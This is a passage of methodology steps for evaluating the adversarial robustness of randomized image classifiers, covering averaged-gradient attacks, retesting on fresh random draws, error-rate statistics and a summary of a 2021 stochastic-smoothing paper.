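3. Attack the random version with averaged gradients, and increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. If the model chooses between a few networks, calculate the expected accuracy exactly and use an attack such as ARC.
4. Retest the best change for each image on fresh draws, and test the original image equally often. With 1,000 answers, an error rate of 2% has a standard error of about 0.4 points.
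5. Report the average error rate for one query. For an attacker who can try $N$ times, calculate $1-(1-p)^N$ for each image and then average the results.

Holding the draws fixed during an attack can also make the search easier. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2021) create training examples this way, keeping one noise draw through all ten PGD steps so that the loss function doesn't change between them. At test time, they take a majority vote over 100 draws. In an evaluation, a change found with a fixed draw may work only for that draw, so the retest in step 4 is essential.
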